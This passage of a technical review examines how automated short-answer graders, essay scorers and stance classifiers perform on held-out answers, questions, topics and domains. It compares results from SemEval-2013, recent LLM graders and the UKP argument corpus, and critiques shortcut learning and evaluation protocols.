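| Three | +0.075 | +0.012 | −0.005 |
| Five | +0.095 | −0.021 | +0.036 |

The gain is largest on held-out answers in every row. Zesch and colleagues found no significant advantage on the other two test sets, and the five-label results do not follow the expected order. They trained on answers to the same question for the first column, answers to related questions for the second, and everything for the third. The two versions in each column had the same training data, so comparing them is fair, but the decline from left to right may partly reflect the change in training data.

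### Topic-specific vocabulary

To study topic words, one first needs a measure of how strongly a word belongs to a topic. Waldis and colleagues use log-odds in their work on arguments about eight topics. The odds of word *w* in topic *t* are its number of occurrences there divided by the number of occurrences of all other words:

*o*(*w*, *t*) = *n*(*w*, *t*) / *n*(not *w*, *t*)

They compare these odds with the odds in all the other topics together, and take the highest value over the topics:

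*r*(*w*) = max over *t* of log [ *o*(*w*, *t*) / *o*(*w*, not *t*) ]

If "uranium" makes up 50 of 100,000 words on nuclear energy and 5 of 700,000 words on other topics, its odds are about 70 times higher in the nuclear energy texts, and *r* is about 4.2 with natural logarithms. The measure does not use the labels, so a word can be highly specific to a topic without favouring either side of the argument. Such a word offers the classifier no shortcut.

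Waldis and colleagues then asked how much language models depend on this information. They used amnesic probing, which removes a property from a model's internal representations and measures how much worse a probe, a small classifier trained on those representations, then does at a task. The procedure has four steps:

1. Sort words into low, medium and high topic-specificity, and train a linear classifier to predict the category from a word's representation *h*.
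2. Find a projection matrix *P* that removes everything this classifier uses. If *W* holds its weights, then *WPh* = 0 for every word.
3. Replace each *h* with *Ph*.
4. Train a probe for another task on the new representations, and compare its score with that of a probe trained on the originals.

The tasks were analysing grammar, recognising names, and detecting stance (whether an argument is for, against or neutral). The effect varied greatly among the language models, all from 2023 or earlier. BERT, ALBERT and BART lost little, and BART gained 3.2 points on one grammatical task. RoBERTa lost much more, and GloVe, which has one fixed representation per word, lost up to 34.6 points. In the most affected models, the gap between known and new topics also narrowed, as one would expect if topic words had been helping mainly on known topics. In the others, the gap stayed the same or grew slightly.

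As a control, Waldis and colleagues removed random information instead of topic information. This did less harm in the cases where removing topic information had clearly hurt. When removing topic information had helped, random removal sometimes helped even more, so those gains probably came from simpler representations rather than from losing topic words.

The largest loss was on labelling parts of speech, which is hard to interpret because that task should hardly depend on topic. The three categories may explain it. Examples from the "high" category are mostly nouns such as "cloning" and "marijuana", the "medium" category has many function words such as "as" and "on", and the "low" category consists of rare words. A classifier can therefore use grammar and word frequency as well as topic to separate the categories, and the projection then removes all three. The experiment is better evidence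 of differences in how models store such information than of how much topic words matter.

### Baselines that reveal shortcuts

A developer can often detect these shortcuts without opening up the classifier, by training simpler ones that have access to nothing else.

- A question-only baseline never sees the answer. If it knows only the question's ID, it learns *b*(*q*) and has nothing to go on when the question is new. If it reads the question's text, it may also recognise a type of question, such as yes-or-no questions, which a guess gets right half the time.
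- A topic-only baseline predicts each topic's most common label. It can beat the overall majority label on held-out questions, but not on held-out topics.
- A word-overlap baseline, such as the SemEval organisers' eight measures, has no weights for particular words, so a change in its score between test sets says more about the test sets than about lost shortcuts. The organisers' baseline scored between 66% and 68% on all three SciEntsBank test sets with two labels, which makes it unlikely that harder questions caused the collapse of CoMeT's bag of words.

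The share of test answers that have the most common label is also worth reporting. When Ott and colleagues held out a topic during development, their bag-of-words model got 74% right and CoMiC got 65%, although they had predicted that CoMiC would do better. But 77% of the answers in that topic were incorrect, so both did worse than labelling every answer "incorrect" would have done.

The question-only baseline has become useful for a newer task, predicting whether a language model will answer a question correctly. Developers train probes on the model's internal activations, hoping to detect whether the model has learned the answer. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, compared such a probe with a classifier whose only input was a representation of the question from a small, separate encoder. The encoder has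 22.7 million parameters and no access to the language model, Llama 3 8B. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, the model's accuracy varied so much by domain that recognising a question's domain was often enough to predict whether the model would answer it correctly.

| AUROC on ParaRel | Same domains in training and test | Held-out domains |
|---|---|---|
| Question-only baseline | 0.826 | 0.576 |
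| Probe on the model's activations | 0.888 | 0.703 |
| Difference | 0.062 | 0.128 |

The probe's AUROC fell by 0.18 on new domains, but its lead over the baseline doubled, so most of what it lost was probably information about the questions that the baseline could also use. Seo and colleagues attribute the lead to the model's awareness of its own knowledge, which is too generous because a small encoder may miss things about a question that a large model represents, such as how obscure a person is. Subtracting the baseline's score is also only an approximate correction, since a probe has less room to improve on a baseline of 0.83 than on one of 0.58.

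## Grading student answers: scores on new answers, new questions and new domains

In the SemEval-2013 competition, eight teams graded the SciEntsBank answers with all five labels. The table shows the weighted F1 that Dzikovska and colleagues reported for each system on the three test sets. The Educational Testing Service has two rows because the results of its two versions differed so much. ETS2 uses the word and character sequences described in the last section, while ETS1 does not. SoftCardinality measures how much two texts overlap.

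| System | Held-out answers | Held-out questions | Held-out topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETS2 | 0.625 | 0.356 | 0.434 |
| CoMeT | 0.598 | 0.299 | 0.252 |
| UKP-BIU | 0.590 | 0.397 | 0.407 |
| SoftCardinality | 0.537 | 0.492 | 0.471 |
| ETS1 | 0.535 | 0.487 | 0.447 |
| EHU-ALM | 0.525 | 0.446 | 0.437 |
| LIMSIILES | 0.419 | 0.456 | 0.422 |
| CELI | 0.372 | 0.389 | 0.367 |
| CNGL | 0.266 | 0.297 | 0.294 |
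| *Median* | 0.535 | 0.397 | 0.422 |
| *Word-overlap baseline* | 0.435 | 0.402 | 0.396 |
| *Most common label* | 0.260 | 0.239 | 0.249 |

### How the ranking changed

ETS2 scored highest on held-out answers, so a school that chose its grader by that score would have picked it. But on held-out questions, ETS2 scored 0.136 lower than SoftCardinality and significantly lower than the organisers' word-overlap baseline. CoMeT, the runner-up on held-out answers, came eighth of nine on held-out questions and last on held-out topics, where it did no better than a rule that always gives the most common label. SoftCardinality came fourth on held-out answers and first on both held-out questions and held-out topics.

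The nine systems' scores on held-out answers and held-out questions have a rank correlation of 0.02, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The correlation between scores on held-out questions and held-out topics is 0.85. Nine systems are too few for a precise estimate, but the contrast is large. A test on new questions would have been a good guide to the best grader for new topics, while a test on new answers would not have helped.

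The systems whose scores fell most relied on words tied to particular questions. This did less harm in BEETLE, which covers a single subject. ETS2 had the best BEETLE score on held-out answers (0.705) and beat every other system by a significant margin on held-out questions (0.614). No system was among the leaders on held-out questions in both corpora. A grader that learns vocabulary may therefore suit a teacher who adds questions to a narrow course but still fail across a broad science curriculum.

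### New questions compared with new topics

Seven of the nine systems scored lower on held-out topics than on held-out questions, and the median change per system was a fall of 0.021. One might expect this, since the questions in a new topic are also new. The medians in the table rise from 0.397 on held-out questions to 0.422 on held-out topics, but this is misleading because a different system is in the middle each time.

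Across the versions of the task with five, three and two labels, scores were higher on held-out topics in 8 of 26 comparisons. CoMeT's score fell from 0.299 to 0.252 with five labels but rose from 0.579 to 0.670 with two. ETS2 showed the opposite pattern, rising from 0.356 to 0.434 with five labels and falling from 0.602 to 0.543 with two. Both versions used the same student answers, so the number of labels alone can change which test set looks harder.

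Dzikovska and colleagues also ran a pilot task on SciEntsBank, in which a system had to decide whether a student's answer expressed one relation from the reference answer, for example that a fruit contains seeds. Only the UKP-BIU team took part. All three versions of its system scored higher on held-out topics than on held-out questions. The best had a weighted F1 of 0.782 on held-out answers, 0.765 on held-out questions and 0.816 on held-out topics. Label frequencies don't explain the high score on topics, because always answering "unaddressed" scored lower on held-out topics (0.478) than on held-out answers (0.540) or questions (0.547).

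Recognising one small relation at a time may depend little on the subject. The relations in the three held-out modules may also have been easier to recognise. Scores from only three modules are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### The number of labels

The drop from new answers to new questions was also smaller when systems had fewer labels. The table gives the best score on each SciEntsBank test set. The first two rows are weighted F1, and the third is macro-F1, which is almost the same as weighted F1 when two labels are about equally common.

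| Number of labels | Held-out answers | Held-out questions | Held-out topics | Drop from answers to questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 0.625 (ETS2) | 0.492 (SoftCardinality) | 0.471 (SoftCardinality) | 0.133 |
| Three | 0.709 (ETS2) | 0.634 (SoftCardinality) | 0.620 (SoftCardinality) | 0.075 |
| Two | 0.768 (CoMeT) | 0.737 (SoftCardinality) | 0.705 (SoftCardinality) | 0.031 |

A likely reason for the pattern is that the finer labels require a classifier to identify how an answer is wrong. Typical misconceptions and half-right answers differ from question to question, while checking whether an answer matches the reference answer is much the same problem for every question. The scale could also explain part of the pattern, because a rule that always picks the most common label gets a higher score with two labels, which leaves less room for scores to fall. This explanation is less likely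 because the best five-label score lost 31% of its lead over that rule, while the best two-label score lost only 10%.

The pattern is weaker than the last column suggests. Each row compares two different systems, so its result applies to someone who can pick the best grader for each test. With two labels, CoMeT's score fell by 0.189, while SoftCardinality's rose by 0.022. The median score fell by 0.138 with five labels, 0.071 with three and 0.076 with two, so going from three labels to two did not reduce the drop further. In BEETLE, the best score fell by 0.09 with five labels and 0.11 with two.

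### Language models on the same test sets

Systems built on pre-trained language models have since raised the scores on SciEntsBank, most of all on new questions and topics. Wang and Ormerod (2024), in *Generative Language Models with Retrieval Augmented Generation for Automated Short Answer Scoring*, tested a grader that looks up similar answers before it decides. It works as follows:

1. Convert every graded training answer into a vector, with an embedding model trained to place answers with the same label close together.
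2. For each new answer, find the training answers with the most similar vectors.
3. Give these examples and their labels to a general language model, along with the question, the reference answer and the new answer, and ask for a label.

The next table compares their results with earlier ones, using the three labels from 2013. The scores are macro-F1 in per cent. The BERT model is a fine-tuned grader from 2019 whose scores Wang and Ormerod quote, and the Claude models are from 2023 and 2024.

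| System | Held-out answers | Held-out questions | Held-out topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoMeT (2013) | 64.0 | 38.0 | 40.4 |
| SoftCardinality (2013) | 55.5 | 46.9 | 48.6 |
| BERT (2019) | 72.0 | 57.5 | 57.9 |
| Claude 2 with retrieval | 73.6 | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku with retrieval | 74.9 | 66.3 | 65.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with retrieval | 78.5 | 74.4 | 73.3 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 6.5 points higher than BERT on held-out answers and 16.9 points higher on held-out questions, which narrowed the gap between the two test sets from 14.5 points to 4.1. A model like Claude 3.5 Sonnet has already learned a good deal of school science, so it depends less on graded examples to recognise a correct answer.

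Wang and Ormerod also varied what Claude 3 Haiku received as input, which shows where its score comes from on each test set.

| Input besides the retrieved examples | Held-out answers | Held-out questions | Held-out topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student answer | 69.5 | 24.3 | 31.7 |
| Student answer and question | 72.7 | 41.1 | 42.3 |
| Student answer and reference answer | 72.8 | 47.3 | 52.6 |
| All three | 74.9 | 66.3 | 65.6 |

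Removing both the question and the reference answer lowered Haiku's score on held-out answers by only 5.4 points, because the retrieved examples already showed how other answers to the same question had been graded. On held-out questions, the same change lowered the score by 42 points. A developer who tested only on held-out answers could conclude that the reference answer hardly matters and leave it out of a system that would need it for every new exam.

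The retrieved examples did not help on new questions. Without retrieval, Haiku scored 67.0 on held-out questions and 65.9 on held-out topics, slightly more than with it. Wang and Ormerod then moved some of the graded test answers into the database. With 40% of them there, the scores rose to 75.8 on held-out questions and 78.8 on held-out topics. This is a useful estimate of what a teacher would gain by grading part of a new exam by hand, though it is no longer a test on new questions. With only 20%, the score on held-out topics was already 77.3, higher than the 74.9 that Haiku reached on the ordinary held-out answers.

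With two labels, the ranking of the test sets by score changes again. Claude 2 scored higher on held-out questions (82.1) than on held-out answers (79.1), and all three Claude models scored 3 to 7 points lower on held-out topics than on held-out questions.

The paper's results on BEETLE with five labels are hard to believe. The three Claude models correctly graded 71% to 74% of the held-out answers, but only 22% to 25% of the answers to held-out questions. Labelling every one of those answers "correct" would have been right 42% of the time. The models' weighted F1 of 0.21 to 0.23 is far below the 0.463 that the 2013 word-overlap baseline scored on the same answers. Wang and Ormerod compare their scores with random guessing and don't explain the drop. A fault in the set-up, such as misleading examples from other questions or a mix-up of labels, seems more likely to have caused it than the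 difficulty of grading new questions about circuits.

### University exams

Two further projects from 2024 used real university exams marked by many different instructors. In *I understand why I got this grade*, Aggarwal, Sil and colleagues (2024) introduced EngSAF, a set of 5,814 answers to 119 questions from 25 engineering courses. They trained on 4,069 answers and tested on 980 held-out answers and 765 answers to held-out questions, but had no held-out topics.

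Aggarwal and colleagues' best grader, a fine-tuned Mistral 7B, correctly graded 75.4% of the held-out answers and 58.7% of the answers to held-out questions. This is a drop of 16.7 percentage points, or 22% of the first score (they report about 23%). Correct student answers made up 41% of one test set and 42% of the other, so a change in label frequencies can't explain the drop.

How they labeled the answers may explain some of it. They labeled an answer correct if it got full marks, incorrect if it got none, and partially correct if it got anything in between. The boundary between "correct" and "partially correct" therefore depends on how readily an instructor gives full marks, which a grader can learn from other answers to the same question but not from the reference answer. Aggarwal and colleagues suggest something similar to explain why GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which weren't trained on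 these marks, were right on less than half of the held-out answers. They didn't test the two models on the held-out questions, which would have helped show whether those questions were harder.

They also tested the fine-tuned grader on a real end-of-semester exam and report 92.5% accuracy, but the 58.7% is the better estimate for a new exam. The end-of-semester exam had only two short-answer questions, with 25 answers to each, and the teaching assistants who checked the labels saw the grader's decision first. It is easier to agree with a proposed label than to arrive at the same one independently.

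Gobrecht, Tuma and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Human Subjectivity and Error*, held out whole courses. They fine-tuned an open language model on exams from IU International University of Applied Sciences. The model takes the question, a reference answer, the maximum number of points and the student's answer as input, and predicts the points. The table shows its mean error as a share of the maximum points, and the correlation between predicted and actual shares.

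| Test set | Share of all data | Mean error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out questions | about 60% | 15.6% | 0.61 |
| Held-out courses | about 1% | 18.6% | 0.64 |

The error was larger on held-out courses, even when Gobrecht and colleagues separated the questions by maximum points. For six-point questions, it was 14.9% on the first set and 18.0% on the held-out courses. But the correlation was slightly higher on the new courses. This can happen if the grader ranks the new answers about as well but scores them too high or too low overall, or if the marks in those courses vary more.

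The comparison probably understates the effect of a new course, because some of the held-out questions come from courses absent from training. It also lacks a test on held-out answers, so the results don't show how much worse the grader did on new questions.

The model's extra error of three percentage points on new courses is small beside the disagreement between human markers. Gobrecht and colleagues asked four tutors to re-mark 1,600 old exam answers without seeing the official marks. On average, the tutors differed from those marks by 28.9% of the maximum points, and the model by 18.3%. However, the tutors had not marked exams in these courses before, while the model had trained on thousands of the university's official marks and may have learned the university's marking habits as well as how to grade.

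### Fine-tuned models in 2026

Sun and colleagues (2026) compare methods on six benchmarks and report SciEntsBank scores on both held-out questions and held-out topics. Their method puts the question, a sample solution, the student's answer and a description of each score level into one input, and the language model picks the level that fits best. They tried four ways of combining the model's representations of these parts. None was best throughout, so the table shows the average macro-F1 over the four, in per cent.

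| Fine-tuned model | Held-out questions | Held-out topics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 66.1 | 67.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 71.1 | 71.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 74.7 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.5 | 72.0 |

Only Mistral did clearly worse on new topics. With the four variants counted separately, the score on new topics was higher in 7 of 16 cases. Variants of the same model differed by up to five points on the same test set, so the differences between the two columns are mostly within the noise. The conventional alternative, a fixed set of output labels, lost 3 to 4 points on new topics with the two smaller Llama models, but scored 68.6 and 68.3 with the 8B model.

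Another language model, GPT-4o mini, wrote the descriptions of the score levels after seeing examples of graded answers. To check what the descriptions contributed, Sun and colleagues replaced them with plain label names such as "partially correct". The scores on new questions and new topics still differed by no more than 3.4 points in any variant, so the descriptions don't explain why the two test sets are about equally hard.

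The main results show that scores are only slightly lower on new topics than on new questions. Because they leave out SciEntsBank's held-out answers, they don't show how much lower both are than scores on new answers to questions used in training. The 2013 and 2024 figures can't supply that comparison, because Sun and colleagues define the three labels differently.

A second experiment suggests why new topics within SciEntsBank are such a mild test. Sun and colleagues trained their models on three English benchmarks together, including SciEntsBank, and tested them on three benchmarks not used in training. These are the scores for Llama 3.1 8B, all from the same variant of the method.

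| Test set | Trained on the same benchmark | Trained on the three English benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| ALICE (German), held-out questions | 69.6 | 53.9 |
| ISTUDIO (English) | 89.8 | 66.5 |
| PT-ASAG (Portuguese) | 68.3 | 41.3 |

The first row is the most informative, because the questions were new to both graders. The 15.7-point difference there comes from changes in the language, the subjects, the wording of the score levels, and the people who marked the answers. In the other two rows, the grader trained on the same benchmark had the added advantage of training on the same questions. Preventing the model from comparing the descriptions of score levels with each other recovered 3 to 7 points, so unfamiliar scoring schemes probably caused part of the loss.

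The three held-out modules of SciEntsBank come from the same collection of primary-school science answers as the training data, and the same project labelled both. Equal scores on new questions and new topics in SciEntsBank show only that a grader can move from one science module to another, which is a much smaller change than moving to another school's exams.

### Pooled test sets and borrowed examples

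*S-GRADES* (Seuti and Ray Choudhury, 2026), a newer benchmark, does not separate the test sets. It brings together 14 datasets of essays and short answers on one website, where researchers can upload predictions and receive scores. Its SciEntsBank test set has 5,835 answers, the same number as the three 2013 test sets combined. The single score for this set is therefore mostly a score on new topics, but it is not labeled as one. The BEETLE test set has 1,258 answers, 65% of them to held-out questions. With only one score per test set, the leaderboard cannot show whether a fine-tuned grader is excellent on known questions but poor on new ones.

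Seuti and Ray Choudhury studied a different kind of generalisation by giving three language models five graded examples in the prompt, then replacing these with examples from another dataset. They measured the change in quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement with human scores and about 0 for chance agreement. This metric penalises each disagreement by the square of its size.

| Source of examples → answers to grade | GPT-4o mini | Llama 4 Scout | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
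|---|---|---|---|
| Essays (ASAP 2.0) → other essays (ASAP-AES) | −5% | −96% | +9% |
| Short answers (ASAP-SAS) → short writing tasks (CSEE) | −13% | −17% | −9% |
| Short writing tasks (CSEE) → essays (ASAP-AES) | −3% | −96% | +13% |

The choice of model mattered more than how different the datasets were. Llama 4 Scout lost nearly all its agreement on essays, whether the examples came from other essays or from short writing tasks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash improved in both cases.

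Such a collapse probably has more to do with scoring scales than with topic. The datasets' scales range from 0–6 in ASAP 2.0 to 0–60 for one ASAP-AES essay set, and a model that copies the range of its examples will give scores on the wrong scale. Seuti and Ray Choudhury also changed the five examples at random within ASAP-AES, and the kappa of all three models moved by only about 0.01, so examples with the right scale were nearly interchangeable.

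### Essay scoring across prompts

In essay scoring, the "prompt" is the assignment that students write about, so a cross-prompt test corresponds to a test on held-out questions. According to *Activations as Features* (2025), which uses language models' internal activations to score essays across prompts, scores are highly sensitive to the prompt and models often fail to generalise to new ones. This is despite essay graders mainly judging organisation, language and argument, which might be expected to carry over better than the facts in a short answer. Because of this sensitivity, some earlier researchers treated each prompt as a separate domain and adapted their graders from one to the next.

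High scores in this field often come from tests on prompts that also appear in the training data. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) discusses a 2025 example by Liu, Lu and Qi, who compared six GPT-based graders on TOEFL11, a collection of English-test essays on eight prompts. Two models fine-tuned on 3,192 of the essays reached a kappa of 0.81. The test sets, of 150 and 798 essays, covered the same eight prompts, so this is a score on held-out answers. Wang and Gayed trained GPT-3.5 on essays from one prompt and tested it on essays from another, a real but very small cross-prompt test. The 2026 paper trains on essays from two prompts outside TOEFL11 and tests on TOEFL11, so no prompt appears in both the training and test data.

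A new assignment may also come with new marking criteria. *When Rubrics Change* (2026) distinguishes between new assignments and new criteria. In a cross-prompt test, students write about something new but the rubric (the description of what earns each score) stays the same. In a cross-rubric test, the essays may be familiar, but the grader has to score them by criteria that were not used in its training, as happens when a teacher revises the rubric or starts to mark a different aspect of the writing.

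Short-answer tests usually change the content and the grading criteria together. In ALICE, Sun and colleagues provide a separate rubric for every question, so a held-out question always has new criteria. In SciEntsBank, a new question comes with a new reference answer, which has much the same effect. Essay scoring with a fixed rubric is therefore one of the few settings where a developer can measure the effect of new content alone. To measure the effect of new criteria alone, a developer could have the same answers marked under two rubrics, train on one set of marks and test on the other.

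## Argument and stance classification on unseen topics

A stance classifier decides whether a text is for, against or neutral on a topic such as gun control. The labels stay the same when the topic changes, as they do in essay scoring with a fixed rubric. But a new exam question usually comes with a reference answer, while a new topic may come with only its name. The input then doesn't include the fact that people who call themselves "pro-life" oppose abortion, or that people who invoke the Second Amendment usually oppose gun control.

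### The UKP corpus and its protocol

The usual test bed is the UKP corpus, which Christian Stab and co-workers published in 2018 and which Waldis and colleagues used for their matched folds. It has 25,492 sentences from 400 web texts on eight topics: abortion, cloning, the death penalty, gun control, marijuana legalisation, the minimum wage, nuclear energy and school uniforms. Annotators labelled each sentence as an argument for the topic, an argument against it, or no argument. The last label covers 56% of the sentences.

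The standard protocol is a form of leave-one-topic-out:

1. Divide the sentences on each topic into training, development and test parts (nominally 70%, 10% and 20%).
2. Hold out one topic, and train on the training parts of the other seven.
3. Choose settings on the development parts of those same seven topics.
4. Test on the test part of the held-out topic.
5. Repeat for every topic and for several random seeds, and average the macro-F1 scores.

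When abortion is the held-out topic, for example, there are 15,514 sentences for training, 1,727 for development and 787 for testing.

The protocol produces no score on known topics, although it easily could. In the abortion round, the test parts of the other seven topics contain 4,322 sentences that the classifier was not trained on. Scoring the same classifier on them would show, without further training, how much its score drops on a new topic. Some of those sentences may come from the same web texts as the training data, so the score on known topics could be a little too high.

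### Scores on the eight topics

*Is Stance Detection Topic-Independent and Cross-topic Generalizable?* (Reuver, Verberne and colleagues, 2021) repeated a 2019 experiment with this protocol, using ten random seeds. BERT-base, a small pre-trained language model, averaged a macro-F1 of 0.617, close to the original 0.613. A support vector machine that used only weighted word counts scored 0.517.

BERT-large scored 0.596, compared with 0.633 in the original experiment. In five of the ten repetitions, it labelled every sentence on one topic "no argument", and the topic was different each time. The other five repetitions averaged 0.636. A classifier that always answers "no argument" has a macro-F1 of about 0.24, so one such failure lowers an average over eight topics by about 0.05, which is more than BERT-large's normal lead over BERT-base. The failure looks like a fault in training rather than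 a failure to generalise. It would probably also show up on the development data, in which case a developer could retrain the classifier without looking at the test topic.

The average also hides large differences between topics.

| Held-out topic | Word counts | BERT-base |
|---|---|---|
| Gun control | 0.515 | 0.530 |
| Abortion | 0.463 | 0.533 |
| Death penalty | 0.482 | 0.562 |
| Marijuana legalisation | 0.323 | 0.607 |
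| Nuclear energy | 0.598 | 0.660 |
| Minimum wage | 0.615 | 0.670 |
| School uniforms | 0.576 | 0.678 |
| Cloning | 0.585 | 0.693 |

BERT-base scored higher than the word-count model on all eight topics. Reuver and colleagues attribute its large average lead to marijuana legalisation, where the word-count model did very badly. This overstates that topic's effect, because BERT-base's lead on the other seven still averages about 0.07.

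On the hardest topics, the main problem was telling "for" from "against". F1 for "no argument" was around 0.80 on every topic. But on abortion, BERT labelled 44% of the arguments in favour as arguments against, and labelled only 33% correctly. Many of the errors were on sentences in which the writer opposes one thing to support another, such as describing gun deaths to argue for gun control. The point that innocent people will die is an argument for gun control but against the death penalty, so a classifier can't apply the label it learned on one topic to the other.

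These scores alone don't show whether abortion is a hard topic or merely an unfamiliar one (annotators also agreed less on some topics than on others). But unfamiliarity seems to matter a great deal. A word-count model trained only on sentences about abortion scored 0.595 on that topic, while BERT-base scored 0.533 after training on more than five times as many sentences about the other seven topics.

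### The loss from known to new topics

Waldis and colleagues measured how much performance drops on new topics by using matched folds, which use the same sentences and the same amount of training data for known and new topics. When they trained linear probes on eight language models, macro-F1 for stance was on average 11.0 points lower on new topics than on known ones.

They ran the same comparison for three other tasks on sentences from the same corpus. The loss was 4.5 points for recognising types of names, 1.2 for identifying grammatical relations between words, and 0.5 for labelling parts of speech. A change of topic brings new vocabulary in all four tasks. For example, the share of names absent from training rose from 35% to 49%. New words did little harm to performance on the grammatical tasks, where the rules for assigning labels hardly depend on the topic.

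The loss also differed between models. The next table gives stance scores for six models, first with a probe and then after fine-tuning, which adjusts the whole model to the task. Waldis and colleagues did not fine-tune ELECTRA.

| Model | Probe, known topics | Probe, new topics | Fine-tuned, known topics | Fine-tuned, new topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 54.8 | 45.9 | 55.4 | 51.4 |
| BART | 60.8 | 44.4 | 69.8 | 61.9 |
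| BERT | 56.9 | 43.0 | 67.2 | 56.6 |
| DeBERTa | 59.8 | 45.8 | 70.1 | 55.9 |
| RoBERTa | 51.8 | 40.1 | 68.9 | 55.5 |
| ELECTRA | 46.6 | 43.1 | – | – |

With probes, BART scored 16.4 points lower on new topics than on known ones, and ELECTRA only 3.5 points lower, but BART still had the higher score on new topics. ELECTRA's gap is small mainly because it did badly on known topics, so a small generalisation gap is not a reason to prefer a model.

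Fine-tuning halved BART's gap and made it the best model on new topics by more than 5 points. Someone choosing by scores on known topics would have picked DeBERTa, which scored 0.3 points higher than BART on those topics but 6 points lower on new ones.

A model's gap can also vary between datasets. Waldis and colleagues repeated the probe experiment on 51,284 tweets about five financial topics. The average loss for stance was similar, at 9.5 points, but ALBERT's loss rose from 8.9 to 24.5 points, while RoBERTa's fell from 11.7 to slightly below zero.

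Larger models did not close the gap in these tests. A probe on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 66.8 on known topics but 44.2 on new ones, no better than BART. The exception was a version of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia pre-trained on data with duplicates removed, which scored 50.4 on new topics, compared with 41.6 for the ordinary version. That is a large difference, but it comes from a single pair of models.

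### More training topics, and a different question

Fine-tuned BERT scored 56.6 on new topics, about 5 points lower than in Reuver and colleagues' experiment with the same corpus. One likely reason is that Reuver and colleagues trained on seven topics, while Waldis and colleagues trained on at most five. The two experiments also differ in training data size and settings, so comparing them doesn't reveal how much each extra topic raises the score.

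In *Investigating the Robustness of Modelling Decisions for Few-Shot Cross-Topic Stance Detection*, Reuver, Verberne and Fokkens (2024) examined whether the number of training topics affects a classifier's score. They preregistered their hypotheses, then trained RoBERTa on 100 examples from each of seven stance datasets. The examples from each dataset covered between 3 and 80 topics, and the number of topics showed no clear relationship with the score.

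This is weak evidence that topic variety doesn't matter, because the seven datasets also differ in their labels and kinds of text, and two of them test on known topics by design. In one set-up, the best scores came from the datasets with 80 and 21 training topics (0.766 and 0.734), while UKP, with five, scored 0.564. A better test would vary the number of topics within one dataset and keep the number of examples fixed. Reuver and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Varadarajan and co-workers that did something close to this with posts from a debate forum and got the best results with the most topics, 32.

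The preregistered study also tested whether changing the task makes a classifier less dependent on the topic. In same-side stance classification, the classifier reads two texts on one topic and decides whether they take the same side. It doesn't need to know which side that is, so it might cope better with new topics. Reuver and colleagues predicted that it would, and the same-side version did have a higher average macro-F1 on the cross-topic datasets, 0.507 against 0.433.

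Most of that advantage came from a dataset that has three labels in the ordinary task but only two in the same-side version. On datasets with two labels in both, the same-side version averaged 0.543 and the ordinary task 0.552. The same-side version scored higher than the ordinary task (0.623 against 0.541) when RoBERTa encoded both texts together and had already been trained on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from or contradicts another. It scored lower (0.468 against 0.554) when the model encoded the texts separately and lacked that training.

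### Topic, domain and language shifts

A new topic is only one way in which test data can differ from training data. Waldis, Hou and Gurevych (2023), in *How to Handle Different Types of Out-of-Distribution Scenarios in Computational Argumentation?*, compared it with new domains and new languages on eleven tasks. They tested two ways of training on labelled examples:

- Ordinary fine-tuning adds a new classification layer to the model and trains the two together.
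- Prompt-based fine-tuning puts the text into a sentence with a blank, and trains the model to fill the blank with a word that stands for the label. This reuses the layer that predicted missing words in pre-training.

The table gives macro-F1 for DeBERTa-v3, which was the best of the three tested models on every task. The third column is for ordinary fine-tuning with a random split.

| Task | New in the test data | Random split | Ordinary fine-tuning | Prompt-based fine-tuning |
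|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two arguments | topics | 89.0 | 78.4 | 78.5 |
| Similarity of two arguments | topics | 78.4 | 75.4 | 79.1 |
| Stance (UKP) | topics | 75.2 | 64.0 | 74.6 |
| Relevance of evidence | topics | 80.6 | 77.3 | 78.6 |
| Stance in multilingual comments | topics | 72.2 | 69.3 | 69.9 |
| Stance in multilingual comments | language | 72.2 | 69.8 | 69.7 |
| Sentiment of multilingual reviews | language | 92.1 | 91.3 | 91.8 |
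| Sentiment of multilingual reviews | product type | 92.1 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
| Sentiment of English reviews | product type | 93.9 | 93.4 | 94.2 |
| Stance in three datasets | dataset | 63.3 | 29.6 | 33.0 |
| Textual entailment in three datasets | dataset | 95.4 | 55.6 | 60.2 |

With ordinary fine-tuning, scores fell by 3 to 11 points on new topics and by at most 2.4 points on new languages. A new language changes nearly every word, but these multilingual models had already been trained on text in all the languages tested.

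Waldis and colleagues classify the last four rows as domain shifts, but the losses range from 0.5 to 40 points. They are small for new product types within one collection of reviews and large for tasks that combine datasets from different projects. Those combined tasks also have the biggest differences in label frequencies between training and test data. Under a random split, a classifier may identify which dataset a text comes from and use that dataset's label frequencies, which would make the scores of 63.3 and 95.4 too high for a fair comparison.

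Prompt-based fine-tuning helped most on UKP, where it added 10.6 points for DeBERTa-v3 and 9.1 for RoBERTa but only 2.3 for BERT. It seems to have removed DeBERTa-v3's gap between random-split and unseen-topic scores there, but the random-split score comes from ordinary fine-tuning and might also rise with prompt-based fine-tuning.

Waldis and colleagues also tried in-context learning, in which a large model gets instructions and four labelled examples in its prompt but is not fine-tuned. On the seven English tasks, the best of three models, Orca-2, averaged 66.2, compared with 71.2 for DeBERTa-v3 with prompt-based fine-tuning. Fine-tuning did better on new topics, where the task stayed much the same as in training. Prompting did better on the two tasks that combine datasets, probably because the model had not learned label frequencies from a different dataset. All of these models date from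 2023 or earlier, so the pattern is more useful than the exact scores.

### Transfer between argument datasets

Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025), in *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, held out whole datasets. They collected 17 English datasets, including UKP, that label each sentence as an argument or not. They drew 850 sentences with each label from every dataset, so differences in label frequencies can't explain their results. They then trained four small language models on each dataset and tested them on all 17.

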